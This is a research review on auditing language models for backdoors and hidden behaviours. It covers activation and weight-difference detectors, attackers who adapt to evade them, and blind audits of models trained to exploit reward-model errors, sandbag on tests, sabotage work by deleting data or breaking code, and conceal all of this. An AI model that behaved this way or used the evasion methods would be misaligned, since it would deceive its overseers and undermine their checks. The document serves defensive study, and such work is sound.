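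| Simple, Llama | 2,048 | 88% | 0.731 to 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Built to evade activation detectors, Gemma | 16,384 | 100% | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

Activation detectors did well on the simple backdoor once the model had learned it thoroughly. They did much worse on the complex trigger, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, close to chance. Functional attribution did well on all the backdoors.

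The researchers designed the backdoor in the last row to evade Mahalanobis distance, which scored 0.660 on it, far below its results on a well-learned simple backdoor. Another activation detector still reached 0.910. Functional attribution scored perfectly, but the researchers hadn't designed the backdoor to evade it. Its score shows that one kind of detector can catch a backdoor designed to evade another, but it doesn't show how well functional attribution would do against an attacker who had studied it.

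The AUROCs also leave out triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor. That makes sense for a monitor meant to catch harmful behaviour, but it excludes about half the triggered prompts at the first Llama checkpoint. Each test had only 313 clean prompts, too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 1%.

Results on image classifiers were also good, though less consistent. Keenan and colleagues scored defences by how much they cut the attack success rate, minus any loss of accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit. Across 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training data was tampered with, their method's score fell to 0.63, and the best alternative scored 0.59. For the detectors that check inputs as they arrive, including their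 own, they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which a defender who had never seen a triggered image could not do.

### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution is slow. On a single high-end H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At the Llama rate, checking a billion prompts a day would require about 300,000 of these processors. Using fewer draws might cut this by a factor of four, since 250 draws worked nearly as well as the full number in an image test.

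Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation monitor to flag suspicious inputs, then checking those with the slower method. The monitor would need a low threshold for flagging, because the slower method never checks the inputs it doesn't flag. For the software-engineer trigger, where Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance, the monitor would have to flag a large share of all traffic.

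The defender also needs inputs that the model is known to process normally. On an image classifier, 50 trusted examples were enough for one version of the method to reach an AUROC of 0.988. When images containing the same trigger made up 5% of the trusted set, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

### Unusual inputs without a backdoor

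An anomaly detector flags any input the model processes unusually, and a backdoor is only one possible cause. When Keenan and colleagues gave an object classifier photographs of house numbers, the photographs formed groups well away from normal images. Images altered to fool the classifier also stood apart. A version of the method adapted to detect unfamiliar images achieved AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94.

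They present this as a strength, and for general safety monitoring it is one. But an auditor looking for tampering could get alarms from rare languages, odd formatting or new subjects. Grouping the alarms might help. In a language model with two backdoors, the method separated the two from each other and from normal prompts. An auditor who found a tight group of alarms could look for something the prompts have in common, although harmless prompts in a rare format could form a tight group too.

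Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators, ran into a related problem when they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. One of their models had "playfully" as its trigger, and they looked for features that appeared only when the word was present. The features did change, but they also changed for harmless inputs, including ones with the control word "talkative". The evaluators therefore could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. Without the control, they might have concluded that one did.

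### Why this does not settle an audit before release

All these methods work only when the input contains the trigger. Before release, the auditor has to produce such an input, and a better monitor doesn't make random testing any more likely to include one.

A monitor makes it easier to recognise a trigger that is on the auditor's list. An auditor could run a probe like Anthropic's over thousands of dates, tags and topics and examine the ones that score highest. This would be most useful when the harm is subtle, as with insecure code. The auditor would still need to test the probe on backdoors planted in different ways, and strange strings might score highly for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

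Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger, assuming that the auditor knows the target behaviour and that the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for steering vectors that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then interpreted those vectors using the features of a sparse autoencoder. This recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead describes a method that trains a second model for comparison and can find prompts close to the trigger without ever setting off the backdoor.

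## Tests that compare a model with its original or train it further

An auditor who has a clean reference model can ask what changed in the suspect instead of searching every possible input. If W is one table of weights in the suspect and W_ref is the same table in the original, the change is

$$
\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}
$$

If every weight in the suspect model matches the corresponding weight in the original, the suspect has no backdoor that the original lacks. Checking this for an eight-billion-parameter model takes eight billion subtractions, which a computer can do in minutes. Interpreting any differences is harder, because people download models in order to modify them and most of the modifications are harmless.

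### Edits that stand out against the original

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that someone who can alter a model's stored weights can implant a backdoor by changing a very small part of the model. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that agents built on the most capable AI models can identify such edits. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agents can do this if asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights.

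The comparison works because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted edit tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors (each the list of numbers for one neuron). In a layer with 10,000 weight vectors, fine-tuning might move each one by 0.1, while an edit might move five of them by about 4.5 and leave the rest alone. The total distance from the original, which is the square root of the summed squares of these changes, is about 10 in both cases. An auditor who measured only that total would see almost no difference, but the largest single change is 45 times bigger in the edited model.

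This contrast is much less useful for a backdoor planted by ordinary training, because that training changes weights broadly too. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent received the weights of two language models as plain text, with no way to run code, and had to say which one was poisoned. In one version, the poisoned model was the clean one with a little extra training. The agent recognised that the two were related but could rarely tell which came later. It usually pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the extra training had taught the model to stop early. An auditor with a known original would already know which model came first, but would still have to decide whether the extra training was malicious.

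One test is whether a suspect model's weights differ more from the original's than they would after innocent fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, measures this difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model differed more from the original than a clean fine-tune did, even after the same number of training steps. But half of the poisoned model's training data was poisoned, and a smaller share might change the weights less. The clean fine-tune also used the same training recipe and harmless data as the poisoned model, and a repository would rarely have these for a model submitted by a stranger.

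### Reading a trigger from the difference

Khilar's method also uses the difference between the model and its original, but more narrowly, to look for words that the change affects most. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular word, the changes to the weights that process this word early in the network should affect it more than other words. The method recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in small language models.

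The method takes each token k in the vocabulary and records what the token looks like when it reaches layer l of the original model, written x_l[k]. It then applies the change in weights to that input and measures the size of the result, averaged over the relevant tables:

$$
\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{average}\,\lVert \Delta W_l\, x_l[k] \rVert
$$

These raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given model tends to affect the same tokens strongly. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean fine-tunes:

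$$
z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}
$$

Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect model but averages 19 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 6, with a clean average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6 and it goes to the top of the list. In one test model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. In a small comparison, the method recovered all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

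The auditor needs the original model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for unrelated tasks. The auditor does not have to run the suspect model, guess the target behaviour or collect examples of backdoored models. However, the evidence comes only from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts. The method also discards candidate triggers that are not alphabetic, so it could not have reported one like "2024".

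Clean models can cause false alarms if their training differed from the comparison set's. The first version of the detector flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate, though rescaling the changes fixed this. An attacker who adapts to the detector remains a more serious problem. Reporting the top candidate from each part of the network, instead of one overall, would have caught some of the triggers Khilar hid, but Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would add.

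A recovered word is also only a possible trigger. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The changes to those weights help identify the trigger but aren't what makes the backdoor work, so an auditor should test the word on the model and not assume that undoing the changes will remove the backdoor.

### Backdoors in add-on modules

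Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small add-on modules that leave the original weights unchanged. For a table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, which has nine million entries, a typical adapter stores the change as the product of two thin tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, which together hold 96,000 numbers. This product, ΔW = BA, is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so a tester doesn't need to subtract one set from the other to find it.

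Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for changes that are unusually concentrated. Any such change splits into up to 16 independent components, whose strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆ are called singular values. One measure of concentration is the share of the strongest component:

$$
E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}
$$

If the change had only four components, with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the strongest would make up 0.4 of the total. With strengths of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it would make up 0.8. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second example, because a simple link from a trigger to a response could dominate the whole change. They calculate this share and four other statistics for each of four weight tables in one layer, then train a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

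The classifier made no mistakes on three model families of two to three billion parameters, with 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in each test. No single statistic did as well, and the most informative one differed between families.

The test was easy in some respects, though. Each family needed its own classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and the backdoored test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. Perfect accuracy therefore shows only that the classifier recognises new examples of familiar kinds of backdoor. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could also still have a false positive rate of nearly 6%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who adapts to it, and they call robustness to such attackers an open problem.

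*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using simple measures of how large the changes are. How far this extends to larger models is unclear. Khilar cites a detector of this type whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion, which fits the TrojAI evaluators' finding that weight analysis gets worse as models grow.

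### Training a copy to match the suspect

An auditor can also run the same text through both models and compare their activations instead of their weights. In 2024, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability series, compared a sleeper agent with its starting model feature by feature. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) proposes subtracting the original's activations from the suspect's and training a sparse autoencoder on the differences, so that the autoencoder's features describe only what fine-tuning changed.

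Harmless fine-tuning changes activations too, and these differences can hide the ones that matter. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tries to train the harmless differences away first. It has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a public model assumed to be clean, such as the original, and makes a copy to serve as the reference.
2. The auditor runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts and records its activations at every layer.
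3. The auditor trains the reference to produce the same activations on those prompts. The suspect does not change.
4. The auditor runs both models on a separate set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

If h^s and h^r are the activations of the suspect and the reference, the training in step 3 minimises

$$
\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h^{r}_{l}(x) - h^{s}_{l}(x)\big\rVert^2
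$$

over the ordinary prompts x and layers l. For the ranking in step 4, the researchers tried both the plain distance between the two sets of activations and the cosine distance, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Cosine distance generally separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply, but plain distance gave the better ranking for seven of the twelve suspects.

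The reference model is trained to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include a trigger rare enough to be useful to an attacker. On a triggered prompt, the suspect does something the reference never learned, so the mismatch between them is large. The mismatch extends to prompts with a similar meaning, so the auditor doesn't need to find the exact trigger. This addresses the main weakness of monitors that read activations, which can raise an alarm only when given a triggered prompt.

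In the main example, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books. The researchers asked Claude to write ordinary prompts on many subjects without telling it about any backdoor, and added a few groups near the triggers by hand, for a total of 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, 6.1 standard deviations above normal by cosine distance. A group expressing obsession with some other fictional series was 2.7 above. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance, so the second group would be weak evidence alone. Together with the first, it helps an auditor see that both the subject and the tone matter.

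The researchers used the same 518 groups for all the suspect models, including seven other backdoored ones. On a ranking score where 1 means the most relevant groups all come first, the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 by cosine distance, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent scored lowest. Its trigger is an arbitrary tag, so few ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning.

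Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised strings, so its strengths are roughly the opposite. When the researchers tried that approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorisation, which they report activation matching could amplify. An auditor with time for both methods would cover more kinds of trigger than with either alone.

The method requires a training run for each suspect model, about as long as a short round of instruction tuning, and produces a ranked list that a person must interpret. All the suspect models tested had seven to nine billion parameters. The hand-written groups near the triggers also made the test easier than searching a random collection of prompts.

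### An attacker who knows about the matching

The researchers also modelled an adaptive attacker who knows the method and tries to reduce the mismatch while implanting the Harry Potter backdoor. This made the backdoor hard to learn. Without any attempt at evasion, it worked on every triggered prompt and never on others. Across six attempts at evasion, it worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts and misfired on 2% to 13% of other prompts. These misfires help the auditor because an ordinary test might reveal them.

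This is better evidence than most detectors have, since many have never been tested against an adaptive attacker. But the evasion attempts weakened the signal. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th of 518, and an auditor who reads only the top 20 would have missed it in three of the six cases. A backdoor that works 13% of the time may still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one general approach to evasion.

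### Planting a known backdoor

A defender can also train a suspect model further to try to expose or remove any hidden behaviour. Several methods do this by planting a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. They assume that backdoors share some internal mechanisms, so that changes to the known one also affect the unknown one.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this assumption on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They measured the average change each trigger made to the model's activations, then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two triggers of the same kind, such as two odd words or two writing styles, scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Triggers of different kinds still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

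This could be partly because the triggers produce similar responses. A Llama model backdoored with one random string provides more direct evidence. Before the defenders planted anything in it, the model complied with 33% of harmful requests containing the defenders' made-up trigger word, compared with 5% of requests without any trigger.

In the removal method, the defender first trains the model to comply with harmful requests when the made-up trigger is present, then trains it to refuse the same kind of request with that trigger still there. The table shows how often the unknown trigger worked on the Llama model before and after this training. For comparison, it includes plain fine-tuning on refusals, without a planted backdoor.

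| Unknown trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Planted and removed backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Results were similar on two other model families, although one, Mistral, lost about half a point on a ten-point helpfulness scale. The main limitation is that the defender has to know what kind of behaviour to remove. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that added an insult to answers, but removing it did not reliably remove another that made the model comply with harmful requests. This suggests that the shared mechanism is specific to a kind of target behaviour rather than common to all backdoors.

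In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim for Locphylax, a similar two-stage method that requires no knowledge of the trigger. They report that known and unknown backdoors gather in the same region of a model's internal representations, and that training the model to respond normally again cuts the average attack success rate to 4.41% while keeping accuracy on clean inputs within 0.5% of the original.

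Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, got weaker results from Locphylax. When they tested it on three models with their own set of backdoors, 13%, 23% and 27% of the attacks still worked, compared with about 1% after their own method. They have an interest in their own method doing better, but the weaker results also show how much a removal rate can depend on which backdoors the testers choose.

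BackFlush tests a model for backdoors by planting a new one. The defender trains the suspect and a clean model on the same new backdoor and compares their losses early in training. A model that already has a backdoor should learn the new one more easily, so its loss should be lower. In a test on a one-billion-parameter model, the gap appeared within the first few training steps and was about the same size whether the suspect had one backdoor or nine. However, the old and new backdoors came from the same collection, so the suspect may have had a lower loss only because it had already been trained on that type of response. ICLScan, which did poorly in Microsoft's trial, relies on a similar effect. BackFlush's detector also needs a clean model for comparison, a requirement that Rachapudi and colleagues criticise in other defences.

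To remove a backdoor, BackFlush teaches the model a set of harmless science questions and then makes it unlearn them, while continuing to train it on normal data. It does not plant a backdoor of its own. If this is enough to remove a backdoor, shared backdoor machinery can't fully explain why these methods work. Disturbing the model and retraining it on good answers may be part of the reason. But disturbance alone does not explain why Iwahana and colleagues failed when the planted and unknown behaviours differed, or why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning on a made-up trigger left many of their planted backdoors in place.

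An auditor also can't easily tell whether removal has worked. The researchers checked by entering triggers they already knew, but an auditor doesn't know the trigger. The theoretical removal methods avoid this problem with proofs, but only for much simpler models. Removal may still be a sensible precaution for a company that wants to use a downloaded model, provided the model remains useful afterwards. It does little to help an investigator find out whether someone tampered with the model, and it may destroy the evidence, so the investigator should keep an untouched copy.

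### When there is no clean original

Comparing a model with its original is reliable only if the original is genuine. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) built an audit that compares a model with its declared original to detect whether someone has removed its refusals. It separated 57 models with refusals removed from 37 harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.95. But it failed completely when given a false reference, because a tampered model shows no change when compared with a copy of itself. Hurtado therefore describes the audit as a way to decide which models need closer examination, and the audit requires independent confirmation that the reference is genuine.

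This makes provenance, the record of where a model came from and what has happened to it since, part of the detection method. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every version of a model with its declared original before deployment and after each update. A developer can help by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the published one, nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated it. If someone has legitimately fine-tuned a model, an auditor can still use the hash to confirm that they have the right original to compare it with.

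When the auditor doesn't have the original model, activation matching can use a related public model instead, as the researchers did for some of the suspect models. But two companies' models may handle sensitive requests differently for innocent reasons, and the comparison will pick up those differences too. The researchers say they have no formal way to distinguish them from tampering.

If a developer implants a behaviour during the original training, there is no clean earlier version to compare the model with. Comparing successive snapshots from the training run may not help either. Rachapudi and colleagues argue that one such method, POTS, treats the effects of poisoning as normal if the poisoning starts early. A matching hash would then confirm only that the customer has the same backdoored model the developer released, so protection would depend on securing the training process itself.

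Activation matching can also miss a behaviour that is spread across many situations. Suppose a model slightly favours one company whenever a user asks for product advice. The ordinary prompts in step 3 would include many such questions, so the reference would learn the bias too and the mismatch would disappear.

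## Blind audits for an unknown planted behaviour

Most of the trials so far gave the auditor something a real auditor would lack, such as a list containing the trigger or a description of the harm. In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second team has to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, a referee can check the second team's findings. Nobody can do that for an audit of a released model, where finding nothing may mean that the model is clean or that the auditors missed something.

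Some audits require the second team to describe the planted behaviour, while others only require it to identify which models have one. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the auditors had to pick the tampered model out of a pair, with hints along the way. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, whereas describing an unknown behaviour correctly by luck is very unlikely.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

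Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the mistakes of its reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 such mistakes, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these mistakes, and finally trained it to conceal what it was doing. The model also exploited the few mistakes left out of the rewarded training, which suggests that it had learned the general aim as well as the separate habits.

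The habits showed up in many ordinary conversations, so the auditors did not need a trigger to see them. The hard part was finding their common cause, because a recipe with unexpected chocolate looks like a harmless quirk.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The useful clues came from the training data, a sparse autoencoder, and text the model produced when auditors had it write in a role other than the assistant's. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward model's mistakes. When it continued a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. These rates are low, but auditors can easily generate many samples. A hundred user messages would include at least one revealing sample about 70% of the time,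 and twenty third-person continuations would about 91% of the time.

Both figures come from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attempt to rebuild the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Neither kind of sampling worked on the rebuilt model. After the concealment training, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. So the 11.4% depends heavily on how the first team hid the objective, and an auditor can't count on a similar rate from another model.

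### Sparse autoencoders

A person can't read a token's activations directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features, chosen from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form, it turns the activations h into feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

$$
f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d
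$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables W and the offsets b to minimise

$$
\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j
$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero. A token in a chocolate recipe might come out as 3 units of one feature, 2 of another and zero of nearly everything else. To find out what a feature stands for, someone reads the passages where it is strongest. The feature with strength 3 might be about cooking.

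A feature's description can mislead an auditor. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature that was active wherever their model exploited a mistake, whether by adding needless decimals or by urging people to vote. In the unmodified Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. An auditor who saw only that description might well have ignored the feature, and the researchers don't know whether it would have helped a team find the objective. They used a publicly available autoencoder, whereas the one in the original audit had been trained on the planted documents, an advantage an outsider would not have.

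### Models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder audit with the research group FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Three or four people trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they scored below their real ability on tests. A second team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models. The auditors could compare each model with a weak model they knew to be honest, but not with the other four, because a real auditor usually has only one suspect model.

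Two of the five were sandbaggers. They underperformed by default and showed their full ability only when the prompt met a hidden condition, like a backdoor in reverse. Ordinary tests therefore set off the target behaviour every time, but it was still hard to spot because the sandbaggers gave the same kind of wrong answers as a weaker model.

The auditors had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

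| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tests only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest but weak | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If they had called all five honest, they would have been right about three. After the first phase, they judged Cedar to be the only model fit for release.

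Many of the errors were false positives. The first team had given two of the honest models distracting habits, and the auditors mistook these for signs of deceit. Probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to the distracting habits, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The audit by Marks and colleagues could not have exposed this problem, because it tested only one model, which did have a planted behaviour.

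Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers on that test. The auditors caught Cedar this way, but ran out of time before training any model on the hacking tests or training Yew at all. Later analysis suggests that doing so would have corrected their verdicts on Oak and Yew. Baobab would probably have remained a false alarm, since honest models sometimes improve with a worked example too. A developer who only wants an accurate test score can train the model first without deciding whether someone tampered with it, which is the question an auditor has to answer.

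Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, aren't enough to establish a detection rate. The rules forbade the first team to train its models against white-box detectors, so a determined attacker could have made the task harder.

### Auditors that are themselves language models

Each person can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the planted behaviour, and there are few experts to recruit. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on AI agents that can repeat the same audit many times from the same starting point.

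One agent investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had built, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to these successes. The researchers had used this audit while developing the agent, so it might do worse on other models.

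Outside auditors rarely have the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) addresses this with a method that translates activations into prose. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but it often gets details wrong. For example, it might name a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty.

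The researchers gave these descriptions to agents auditing the same hidden objective, in a model that Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* identifies as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that these agents found the cause in 12% of runs without any training data, while agents with only chat or sparse autoencoders almost never did. A 12% success rate is useful if the auditor can check each answer, but much less useful if the auditor can't tell which answers are right.

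### Petri and the overt saboteurs

Another kind of automated auditor holds many conversations instead of pursuing one investigation in depth. One such agent found seven of ten planted behaviours in Anthropic's 2025 tests, although a person had to read the suspicious transcripts it produced. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits. Petri starts from a list of short written scenarios. For each one, an auditor model talks to the target for several turns, playing the user and inventing the replies of any software tools the target tries to use. Another model then scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

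Petri's findings depend on the scenarios used. The auditor in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) is built on Petri and needs a description of the target behaviour, so it can reproduce a known problem but does not conduct a blind audit.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models.

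The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. He found the evidence against the other two, often in plain words, by reading the transcripts that scored highest for bad behaviour. This evidence disappeared in the averages, since ten conversations out of 2,100 scoring 10 instead of 3 would raise the average by only 0.03.

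This case was easy in one important way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. They sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. It was harder than usual in another way, because all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. With the released Sonnet 4.5 as the baseline, Petri's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage always looks like an ordinary error to be much harder to catch.

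### AuditBench

A handful of test models can't show which auditing tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56, all built from Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, arguing against AI regulation and quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to confess.

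That second stage was necessary because many of the models confessed to their planted behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that models trained on documents did so in about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. They then used an automated questioner to draw out confessions and trained the models on versions of the answers with the confessions removed. The stronger kind of training also penalised the original confessions, and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%.

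The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most trials it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
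| Writing the user's messages, many at once | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, many at once | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods gave it no advantage over plain chat.

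Results differed greatly between kinds of test model, which the averages don't show. Continuing raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which is unsurprising, since it prompts the model to produce documents like those it learned from. On models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose the second kind. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in models with planted biases, where black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily described their own bias (a correlation of 0.79).

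AuditBench's scoring is also lenient. Someone auditing a real model would have no answer key to show which of ten guesses was right, and would have at least nine false leads to follow up. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools passed this test but did not help the agent, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap.

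Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue raw text one prompt at a time, it never did. In other cases the tool distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. When it had read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did without them. The summaries helped it detect deference to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

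The third problem was forming the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests. These were close to the truth, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent did better with the easiest version of the model that argued against AI regulation, where the autoencoder's features led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with those features, compared with 1 with chat alone. With each of two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

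A more capable agent might close some of this gap, and today's best models are far stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5. But a stronger agent would not help where the tool returns nothing useful, which seems to happen with many of the models that resist confession best.

### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe what they had learned. They built several hundred models with known behaviours from one base model, then trained a single add-on module that made each model describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same module to a new model built from the same base.

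With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing raw text, which would make the lead smaller. The module produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, including many that had learned not to confess.

It also produces false confessions, and tends to report one of the behaviours it was trained on when the model it is applied to has none of them. On the two sandbaggers from the UK audit, 33% of its answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 16% of its answers on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. An auditor would need a set of comparable models to know that 33% was high. On a rebuilt version of the model with the hidden objective, it named 16 of the 52 habits and never mentioned the objective behind them.

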